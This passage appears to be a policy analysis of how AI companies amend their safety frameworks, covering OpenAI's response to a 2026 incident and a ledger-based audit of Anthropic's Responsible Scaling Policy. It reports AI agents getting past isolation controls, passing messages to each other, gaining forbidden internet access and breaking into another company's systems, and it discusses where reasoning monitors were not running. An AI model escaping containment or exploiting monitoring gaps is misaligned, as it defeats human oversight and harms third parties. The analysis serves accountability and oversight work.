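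The revision put five other dangers into new "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promised to study these dangers and develop tests for them, but it set no threshold that would require safeguards. Few people commented on this at the time, but it mattered a great deal in July 2026.

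### The rival-release clause

The most disputed addition allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI requires itself to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes outside the company. If anyone can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm but burden the company and its customers as much as before. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, saw the revision as part of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought it showed that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone".

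The conditions partly address this criticism, because OpenAI can't quietly copy a careless rival. They work less well if several companies adopt the same clause. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and a careless developer releases a model whose safeguards score 3. Three other developers, each at 9, could all drop to 4 and still be more protective than the careless one. Each could argue that its own change adds little risk, since a badly protected model is already available. But the public would face four poorly protected models instead of one. The condition on overall risk prevents this only if each company accounts for what the others are likely to do.

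It is also hard to confirm that the risks have changed. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI often doesn't know what standards other laboratories follow. Anthropic's competitor-related commitments depend on similar information. OpenAI's August 2026 announcements all tightened its requirements, and none invoked the clause.

### From the July attack to the November account

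In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

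Executives at other AI companies demanded details. OpenAI promised a technical report and said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

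On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

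The framework worked much as its drafters intended in the case of Astra. OpenAI had decided years earlier that a model at this level would need protection during development, and it acted before it was certain Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider changes. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It had also isolated its research systems more strictly. It said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules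 post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress.

More incidents followed. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. Four days later, a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

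On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence a company should have before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run, and a run should stop automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

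OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes current practice at each stage from research to public release. It covers much of what a new framework would need to, but it doesn't replace the 2025 text. OpenAI was still using the old levels that month. On 5 November it rated its new model GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

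### What the framework had left uncovered

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it acknowledged that these "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". (Inference means running a model to get answers or actions.) OpenAI had concentrated them on what it considered the riskiest work, major training runs and its staff's use of frontier models. The monitors weren't running on the July tests. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

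The framework's levels did little to close this gap. The duty to minimise risk during development began only at Critical, and the duty at High applied before release. The model behind the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If it was also High, the framework left OpenAI largely free to choose which tests to monitor, because nobody planned to release the model. "Undermining safeguards" fairly describes what the agents did, but OpenAI had made that a research category.

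Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in late July, before the finding on Astra, some experts argued that the attack showed the model belonged at a higher level, Critical. The agents had used previously unknown flaws to break into another company without being instructed to, which resembles the second half of OpenAI's definition of Critical. But the definition concerns a single model, and in July many agents pooled their work. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently didn't accept the experts' view.

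If the experts were right, the framework already required stronger safeguards and OpenAI failed to notice that the requirement applied, so OpenAI most needed better tests. If OpenAI was right, the framework's text had a gap. A new framework should at least specify how to rate a group of cooperating agents, because a threshold written for one model can fail to cover what they do together.

### Whether a trigger could have exposed the gap

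OpenAI had a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

An incident trigger might therefore have read, "any model that gains forbidden internet access starts a review". Suppose it had the same deadlines as the invented developer's biology trigger, and OpenAI staff had noticed the access on 26 May, the date of the first case in OpenAI's timeline. The officer would have had to report it by 28 May, and the trust would have had to confirm it by 11 June. The review would have been due by 11 July, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face.

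A trigger that only started a review would probably have been too slow. The trigger also had to stop the affected kind of test until someone had explained the access. That would cause some needless pauses, since a simple configuration mistake might let a model reach a harmless web page. A short check could clear such cases within a day, if the people doing it had the authority to keep the test stopped.

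A simpler trigger for review would not have required an incident. Once a quarter, staff could list every kind of run in which a model uses tools, check whether monitoring covers each one, and start a review if any is unmonitored. This would have exposed the gap even though OpenAI misjudged the model's abilities, because the check depends only on knowing where the monitors are running.

OpenAI's tests suggest that better coverage would have helped. The company estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also believes that the safeguards it already used for customers in July would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But OpenAI made these estimates after the incident, when it knew what to look for and had used that knowledge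 to improve its monitors. The estimates are fairly good evidence that the agents' activity was detectable, but weaker evidence about how well the same tools would detect a different kind of attack.

### Changing practice first and the text later

OpenAI's quickest changes were operational. Right after the incident, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. It later required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's security monitoring had raised its alarm eight days after the break-in. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes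 that it is false.

These measures required substantial computing power and delayed research. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. Many research projects also stayed paused for weeks while staff moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety research.

Waiting for new wording before doing any of this would have been a mistake. But a text adopted in July would not have reflected what the investigation found in August, and even one adopted on 18 August might have needed changes a month later, when another model got past the network controls. Because OpenAI was learning quickly, a short delay in writing permanent rules was reasonable.

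By early December, however, 15 weeks after the August announcement, outsiders still had no text showing which rules applied. Suppose OpenAI had run an unmonitored test of a High model in October. The 2025 framework might have allowed it, but the August post described monitoring as "required". A company can stop following a blog post without amending its framework, so a redline of the framework would show no change. The September guidelines describe what safety cases *should* contain, so readers also had to guess which parts OpenAI had made compulsory.

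This uncertainty matters for accountability because anyone who wants to know whether an incident broke OpenAI's own rules first has to work out which rules were in force that day. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit cites 80 incidents that allegedly showed a loss of control. Constantin reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, so it is also unclear who is responsible for the rewrite.

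The outside assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November could fill some of the gap. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it could report whether the monitors are working. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Even with full access, an assessor needs a settled text of the framework to judge whether OpenAI is complying with it.

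### A procedure for emergency revision

A framework can allow for both speed and clarity by including an emergency procedure in advance. In the version below, any of several named officers can act alone, but only to make the rules stricter. If they could also loosen the rules, a company could declare an emergency because a rival had launched a product, and weaken its safeguards without the usual approval.

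Day 0 is the day the company learns of the incident. For OpenAI, this was 20 July.

| Step | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the affected work | Day 0 | Paused risky research runs immediately |
| Publish the restriction, the models it covers and who can lift it | Day 3 | Disclosed its role on day 1 and described the restrictions in detail on day 29 |
| Publish an inquiry by people who didn't run the affected work | Day 45 | Published its own report, and METR and Redwood published theirs, on day 37 |
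| Publish a draft amendment for comment | Day 60 | Had apparently published no draft by day 134 (1 December) |
| Vote on the amendment; the restriction expires | Day 90 | Announced no vote or expiry date |

OpenAI did well on the steps that directly reduced danger, and it finished its inquiry before the deadline. The independent report is especially valuable because a company that investigates itself may prefer to find a gap in its rules rather than a breach of them. The inquiry should establish which one occurred, since an amendment can't correct a failure to follow a rule that was already adequate.

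The restriction has an expiry date to force a decision, so that an emergency rule made by one officer doesn't become permanent without anyone else approving it. But a company could let the date pass and quietly return to its old practice. To prevent that, the restriction should stay in force for as long as the inquiry or the vote is late, and the board should have to give public reasons if it lets the restriction lapse.

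OpenAI's paused projects could resume only when they met the new security standard. For a single project, this condition works better than an end date, because a system that is still insecure on day 90 is still dangerous. The monitoring requirement, however, has no end date and applies to every sufficiently capable model, so it works like a permanent rule and belongs in the framework.

The September incident would have tested this timetable because it came on day 62, two days after the draft was due. Officers could have imposed a new restriction at once, and the drafters could have used the comment period to correct any errors the incident revealed. If they needed longer, the vote could have been postponed and the restrictions would have stayed in place.

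OpenAI could have avoided much of the uncertainty with a short interim amendment. By 18 August it had a clear sentence stating which training runs and evaluations needed monitoring. It could have added that sentence to the framework the same day, marked it as temporary, and spent the autumn working on the rest.

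## How small amendments add up, and how to detect it

Most amendments are much smaller than the rewrite OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack. A company lengthens an interval, drops an example or changes "will" to "may", and its directors compare the new wording with the version in force. They can then see what that one amendment does, but not how much the last ten together have changed the text.

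### The arithmetic

The figures in this illustration are invented. A safeguard starts with a strength of 100 points, and the company approves any amendment that moves it by at most $e$ points from the last version. After $n$ amendments, the safeguard can have moved by

$$n \times e$$

points. With a limit of 5 points, ten amendments can remove half the safeguard without any of them breaking the limit.

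If each amendment instead leaves the safeguard with 95% of its remaining strength, ten amendments leave $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the original strength, and twenty leave about 36%. Each loss is smaller than the last because it is 5% of a smaller amount, but fourteen amendments still bring the safeguard below half its original strength.

Companies also tighten their rules. If the safeguard goes through twenty changes of five points each, and each change independently has a 70% chance of loosening it and a 30% chance of tightening it, the expected result is fourteen loosenings and six tightenings, a net loss of 40 points. But there is about a 5% chance that the safeguard ends up no weaker than it began. And if loosening and tightening are equally likely, there is still a 6% chance of losing 40 points or more. A large net loosening in one framework over so few changes is therefore weak evidence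 that something is pushing the changes in that direction.

Real commitments can't all be measured on one scale. If a company drops a promise to pause training and starts publishing a yearly risk report, there is no common unit for comparing the two changes. Changing "will" to "may" can make a commitment optional, while extending a deadline from 90 days to 95 may make no difference. Safeguards also depend on each other, so making a test less sensitive weakens every protection it triggers. Counting the changes that strengthen commitments and those that weaken them, and reading the serious ones closely, is therefore more useful than calculating a total score.

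### Which way companies have moved

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Zhu counted a change if it altered what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share is close to the invented 70%, but it depends on how the changes are counted. Zhu treated changes that were stricter in one way and looser in another as weakenings, and leaving them out lowers the share to 70%. The companies also added 173 new commitments, which aren't among the 306. Counting each of those as a tightening would lower the share to 48%.

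That lower figure is probably too generous, because new commitments may be minor and 57 of them came from Meta's 2026 revision alone. Companies seem mostly to loosen their existing promises while adding new ones. This can hurt anyone relying on an old promise, even when the framework as a whole gets longer and more detailed.

The loosening also came in bigger steps than assumed in the arithmetic. Three major revisions, two at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, account for 133 of the 230. Zhu's total leaves out Anthropic's smaller amendments, for which the company had published redlines, so it understates how much change happens in small steps. Still, drift by amendment doesn't require many separate amendments, because one large revision can contain dozens of small changes that get little attention.

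### What could push changes in one direction

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by law professor Eugene Volokh, examines how one decision can make a later, less welcome one more likely. It deals mainly with legislation and courts, but several of its mechanisms apply to companies. People have little time, so they ignore small changes or defer to whoever proposes them, and objecting can make them look petty or extreme. Journalists are less interested in the sixth or seventh step of a series than in the first. A first step can also make the next one easier. For example, if a company makes outside testing optional, the testers may find other work, and dropping the tests altogether then causes little disruption.

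A change can also shift power. In one of Volokh's examples, voters oppose a handgun ban by 52.5% to 47.5%. A law that makes guns harder to buy then reduces gun owners from 50% of voters to 40%, and support for the ban rises to 53%, although neither owners nor non-owners have changed their views. An AI company could shift power similarly by moving a decision from independent trustees to its chief executive. That amendment might not loosen any safeguard, but it would make every later loosening easier.

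If Volokh's account of small changes applies to AI frameworks, a series of small loosenings should meet less resistance than the same loosening proposed all at once. The account would be less plausible if directors rejected small loosenings as often as large ones, or if companies reversed small loosenings as often as they extended them. The three big revisions are some evidence against it, since Anthropic and OpenAI were evidently willing to make large changes in public. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely among rational people with unlimited time and simple preferences. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article, likewise holds that one step makes the next more likely but not inevitable.

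The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. The shuttles came back safely, so engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as a normal risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen while people follow their organisation's procedures and believe they are being careful.

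An AI company following this pattern would loosen its rules after near misses because nobody was hurt. A company that tightened its rules after harmless near misses would be evidence against it. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It resumed its cyber tests soon after the July outage but halted work on its most capable models after the September network incident. By then people still had the Hugging Face attack in mind, so a better test will be how OpenAI treats a similar incident after two years without a serious one.

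Even people who watch closely may judge a change against the wrong starting point. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured decline from there. Stocks had already fallen by then, so scientists underestimated how much had disappeared in total. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

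Google DeepMind's framework shows how a baseline can shift. By Zhu's count, version 3.0 loosened 17 of the commitments in version 2.0 and tightened 7, while version 3.1 loosened 6 and tightened 10. A reviewer who starts with version 3.0 therefore sees more tightening than loosening, but the two revisions together made 23 loosenings and 17 tightenings, and added 19 new commitments. Some of the later changes may have reversed earlier ones, so only a direct comparison of versions 2.0 and 3.1 could show the net change. If Pauly's idea applies here, new staff and regulators will know the latest version and have little idea what the first one promised. That prediction would be wrong if new reviewers regularly cited the first version.

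The last mechanism works even when everyone remembers the original text. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when people vote by majority on several issues at once and no option beats all the others, whoever sets the agenda can generally lead them from any starting point to any other. This works if, in each vote, people choose whichever of two options they prefer without thinking ahead.

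In this invented case, three directors each care about a different safeguard, scored out of 10:

| Text | Security | Testing | Disclosure | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 8 | 8 | 8 | |
| First amendment | 9 | 9 | 4 | The security and testing directors |
| Second amendment | 10 | 3 | 5 | The security and disclosure directors |
| Third amendment | 1 | 4 | 6 | The testing and disclosure directors |

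Each amendment passes by two votes to one, but all three directors end up with less of what they care about than they had at the start. If the chair asked them to choose between the original and the version after the third amendment, all three would choose the original.

McKelvey's result predicts narrow votes, majorities that change from one amendment to the next, and managers who decide the order of proposals. Unanimous votes would be evidence against it, and so would directors often rewriting managers' proposals. It doesn't apply if the directors disagree only about how strict the framework should be overall, because then the middle director's preference wins. At Anthropic, managers control which amendments reach the board, but the changelog doesn't include how directors voted, so outsiders can't check the other two predictions.

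### Telling learning from erosion

Defenders of a company that has repeatedly loosened its rules can argue that it was correcting mistakes. The people who wrote the first version knew less than anyone who has revised it since, so there is no obvious reason to treat their text as the standard.

Strict rules can also do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But if a rule puts a company under strong pressure not to report test results honestly, loosening it could improve safety.

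This is a good reason not to treat every loosening as a loss, but the first version is still useful. Comparing a framework with an early version shows how far it has changed, even if the early version wasn't the best one. Three further questions help to show whether it should have changed.

The first question is whether anyone knew the reason for the change before the rule became inconvenient. If the safety officer wrote in January that a test was unreliable, dropping it in September is easier to defend, even with a launch due in October. A reason that appears only after a model fails the test may still be true, since people often find the faults in a rule when they first apply it, but the company should need stronger evidence for it.

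The next check is whether the evidence supports the reason, and someone outside the company should be able to verify that evidence. A company's claim that it couldn't follow a rule is more convincing if it seriously tried to. For example, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 proved feasible, so the company couldn't justify dropping them by calling them unworkable.

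Finally, did the company replace the lost protection with one that guards against the same harm and binds the company about as firmly? It doesn't need to if the evidence shows that the old rule protected nobody.

The rule for Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap excludes one kind of bad reason: Anthropic aims not to lower its goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It hopes this will force different parts of the company to do difficult work that commercial priorities might otherwise crowd out. It must also discuss changed and missed goals in its risk reports. The reasons for past changes are in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), its public archive of former goals, so outsiders can apply the three questions themselves:

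| Change in 2026 | Reason known before the goal became costly? | Evidence | Protection replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first phase of a trial of extremely secure research systems moves from 15 May to 30 September | Announced ten days before the deadline | A judgement that other security work would do more good | Mostly. Staff did the other work, and Anthropic later said it had broadly met the goal, though it had not focused on physical security |
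| Anthropic stops routinely checking a sample of training data against its published principles for Claude | Announced 18 days after the goal's target date | The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a repeat flagged nothing | The existing reviews |
| Anthropic attacks its own safety arguments less extensively than it had planned | Announced 18 days after the target date | No reason given for doing less | No new goal so far |

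Dropping the data check looks most like learning, because Anthropic tried the check and reported that it found nothing. But the check may have found nothing because it was bad at detecting violations. Anthropic could have tested this by planting data that violated the principles and seeing whether the check caught it.

The weaker attacks on Anthropic's safety arguments look more like a shortfall, which the company openly admitted. It then retired the whole goal, and it has no dated alignment goal while it considers which ones work best. Whether this broke the rule depends on how one reads the word "simply", since Anthropic gave a further reason for retiring the goal. The rule also covers only what the company is unable to do, so it allowed Anthropic to postpone the security trial by choosing to do other work first.

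On the Roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) describes the exception slightly differently, as covering goals it "simply can't execute". Both versions would be stronger if they required evidence that a goal was mistaken before Anthropic could lower it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the Roadmap contains public goals and no commitments. He is right, and Anthropic says so itself, but the archive makes these goals easier to audit than many firmer promises elsewhere.

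### Keeping a ledger

A ledger of commitments lets someone follow each promise through every later version. The method has five steps:

1. Choose an anchor version before looking at the changes, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most convenient answer. Save a copy.
2. Split it into single commitments and number them. "We will test every model and publish the results" is two commitments.
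3. After each amendment, record the old and new wording and code the change as tighter, looser, clearer, moved or removed. List new commitments separately.
4. Have two people code the changes independently. At least one should come from outside the company.
5. At fixed intervals, compare the current text directly with the anchor.

These entries use real changes:

| Earlier text | Later text | Code | What the company told readers |
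|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind sets a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The same, from "historical rates" | Looser | It had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | OpenAI may use outside evaluators at its discretion | Looser | Nothing |
| OpenAI's framework covers persuasion | Other OpenAI policies cover it | Moved | Other policies would cover it |
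| Anthropic will update its public principles for Claude within 90 days of "relevant internal updates" | It will do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new principles | Clearer and looser | It had "clarified" the language |
| Anthropic will check a sample of training data against those principles | None | Removed | The check had found nothing new |

The fourth entry shows why "clearer" and "looser" need separate codes. If Anthropic changed its principles on 1 January and deployed a model trained on them on 1 June, the old text, read plainly, would require publication by 1 April, and the new text by 30 August. It is easier to check compliance with the new wording, because outsiders can often see when a model comes out, but the new wording can allow a delay of several months.

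Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to code. Without the "2x", the company could apply it earlier or later than before. Zhu coded the change as a weakening, which is reasonable because readers can no longer use the number to check the company's judgement, but another coder might have called it unclear.

Two coders can agree often by luck. If each calls 80% of changes looser and 20% tighter, choosing at random, they will agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of the time. Researchers therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by luck, one common measure is

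$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Coders who agree on 90% of changes in this example score $(0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.69, which is respectable but far from perfect. Hiding the dates and shuffling the order of the two texts may also help, so that a coder who expects erosion can't tell which came first.

The last step matters because adding up the ledger can give a different result from comparing the two texts. An amendment may restore what an earlier one removed, and several small clarifications may together change what a rule means. Applying both versions to the same past cases can make the comparison concrete. Suppose the invented developer whose models scored 35, 48, 62, 71 and 80 on its biology test raises the threshold from 60 to 72 in four steps of three points. Two of the steps change nothing for these models, and the other two each exempt one. The new rule covers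 one model, while the anchor covered three.

Besides wording, the ledger needs a column for how the company has interpreted each commitment and whether it complied. Gallagher describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI had not changed the text of its promise, but said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

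### What existing trackers have found

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. Its Watchtower site logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and apparent violations. Gallagher sorts the recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed the rules, and concludes that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The individual cases are useful because readers can check them against public documents. But a list of failures leaves out the promises companies kept against their own interests, so it can't be used to estimate how often commitments fail.

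Zhu measured whether readers could learn about a change from the company's own account of the revision. Eight of the twelve revisions had such an account, and the other four were xAI's. In those eight, companies did not describe 64% of the material changes in enough detail for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of commitment counts as disclosure. Under the stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

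Vaughan's work on Challenger offers an innocent explanation for some of the omissions from changelogs. In a large organisation, the people who write the changelog know about the changes they intended and may not notice the rest. Zhu points out that this explains why changelogs omit changes, but not why they omit weakenings more often than other changes. Organisations that want to look good to outsiders would produce that pattern, but so would staff who are more excited about the new safeguards, and Zhu doesn't claim to know anyone's motives.

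These findings need checking by people. All the coders except Zhu were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which may make the same mistakes. On a sample of fifty commitments, two of the coders agreed closely with the final codes on what had happened to each commitment, scoring 0.92 on a measure similar to $\kappa$. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had disclosed the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes loosen existing commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact figures for undisclosed changes.

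Most other trackers assess frameworks at a single moment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also examined changes in some frameworks and found that certain commitments had weakened without clear justification. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas, but much of it concerns things other than frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve companies' policies have in common without scoring them.

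Repeating these assessments every year would show some drift, but a company that drops an old promise and adds an unrelated one may get the same total score as before. Drift would be easier to see if companies stated the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. Readers would notice if "one in a million" became "one in a thousand", but "acceptable risk" can change meaning without any change in wording. Every company they assessed scored below 25% on stating such a limit.

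Trackers also need reliable copies of the old texts. Zhu found nine cases of a company replacing a file without giving it a new version number or address, and two of these replacements made material changes. Automatic copying would catch such replacements. Open Terms Archive already does this twice a day for 56 policies and terms from 12 generative AI services, and the same approach would work for safety frameworks.

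### Comparing the remedies

Under anchored approval, directors compare each proposal with the anchor as well as the version in force. This would have stopped the third amendment in the voting example, and it also helps counter shifting baselines and people's tolerance of small changes. It takes little work, because it only requires putting the old text beside the new one. The main problem is that anchors go out of date and eventually need replacing. If a company can choose a new anchor whenever it likes, it can leave years of loosening out of later comparisons. Replacing the anchor should therefore take the same vote as changing a core commitment, after a full comparison of the old and new anchors.

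A company can also limit cumulative loosening. For example, once staff have loosened three commitments within two years, it might require the strictest approval procedure for every further loosening. People will try to get around such a limit by packing several loosenings into one amendment, which the company can prevent by counting commitments instead of amendments. They will also try to offset a serious loosening with trivial tightenings, so a tightening should earn credit only if it protects against the same harm as the commitment that was loosened.

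Such a limit could make some useful changes easier. Volokh observes that people may reject a good proposal only because they fear what it will lead to, and that a firm legal limit can free them to accept it. A trustee who knows that the company can't loosen more than three commitments may be more willing to approve the first. Without a limit, the trustee might reasonably oppose even small loosenings unless the benefits are large, as Volokh suggests for some areas of law.

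Loosened provisions can also expire. If each lasts a year unless the company renews it with fresh evidence, mistakes don't stay in force merely because nobody goes back to them. How well this works depends on how easily the company grants renewals. If it loosens four provisions a year and renews a share $r$ of those that come up, the number in force eventually settles at

$$\frac{4}{1 - r}.$$

The figure is 8 if half are renewed and 40 if 90% are renewed, so directors who approve renewals out of habit get little benefit from the rule. Expiry suits loosenings that rest on a prediction, such as a claim that existing reviews will catch whatever a discontinued check would have found.

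None of these rules works well if the company alone decides what counts as a loosening. This is the best argument for outside audit. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its current framework will accept every past loosening as the new standard. Anthropic's yearly outside review, which covers procedure, has this limit. An auditor looking for drift would need the anchor, the ledger and permission to publish disagreements about how amendments are coded.

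Zhu proposes making gradual weakening easier to detect by requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. Under California's law and the EU Code, a company currently only has to describe its changes in general terms. A full list would take little extra work for a company that already kept a ledger of changes, and anyone could check the list against the old and new versions of the framework. In Europe, the AI Office could start without a new rule because it already receives every signatory's updated framework.

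## A worked audit: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 1.0 to the present

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of amendments of any company framework, which makes it a good test of the ledger method. The natural baseline is version 1.0, dated 19 September 2023, in which Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

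Anthropic kept version 1.0 for 392 days. It issued version 2.0 on 15 October 2024 and versions 2.1 and 2.2 on 31 March and 14 May 2025, then changed nothing for 286 days. It issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and four more versions over the next 134 days, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Version 3.4, the last of these, was apparently still in force in early December. Zinner cited it as the current policy on 12 November.

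### Sixteen changes

The ledger below covers the most important changes and a few minor ones. The reasons come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from the company's announcements. A second coder would probably code some of the changes differently.

| Version | Change | Code | Anthropic's reason | What replaced the lost provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
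| 2.0 | The interval between full rounds of tests grows from three months to six | Looser | Teams tested often at the expense of testing well | Nothing |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided now needs more testing, where it used to need stronger safeguards | Looser | Abilities at the chosen level didn't justify those safeguards | More tests and faster preparation |
| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from a threshold, where it used to run tests specified in advance | Mixed | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | The argument |
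| 2.0 | The policy no longer sets a sixfold safety margin between tested models and a threshold | Looser | Nobody could yet predict the right margin | Informal forecasts |
| 2.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | New | Such AI could bring rapid, unpredictable advances | |
| 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it develops models at the current level | Removed | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels | A promise to reconsider every threshold after each upgrade of safeguards |
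| 2.1 | A threshold for AI that substantially helps moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction | New | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | |
| 2.2 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | The few employees who could steal a model add little risk | Nothing |
| 3.0 | Anthropic no longer promises adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors do | Looser | A lone pause could leave the world less safe | Company plans, industry recommendations and commitments that depend on competitors |
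| 3.0 | Risk Reports every three to six months | New | An earlier report on safeguards had proved useful | |
| 3.0 | Outside review of some Risk Reports | New | To subject the company's reasoning to public scrutiny | |
| 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given | |
| 3.3 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Unclear | To track the danger more closely | New wording |
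| 3.4 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, where they used to go to all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company | Lightly redacted reports for everyone else |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made a redaction | Tighter | None given, though it already did this | |
| 3.4 | The AI research threshold excludes a steady or slowing pace of progress | Clearer and looser | A steady pace may never turn into runaway acceleration | Nothing |

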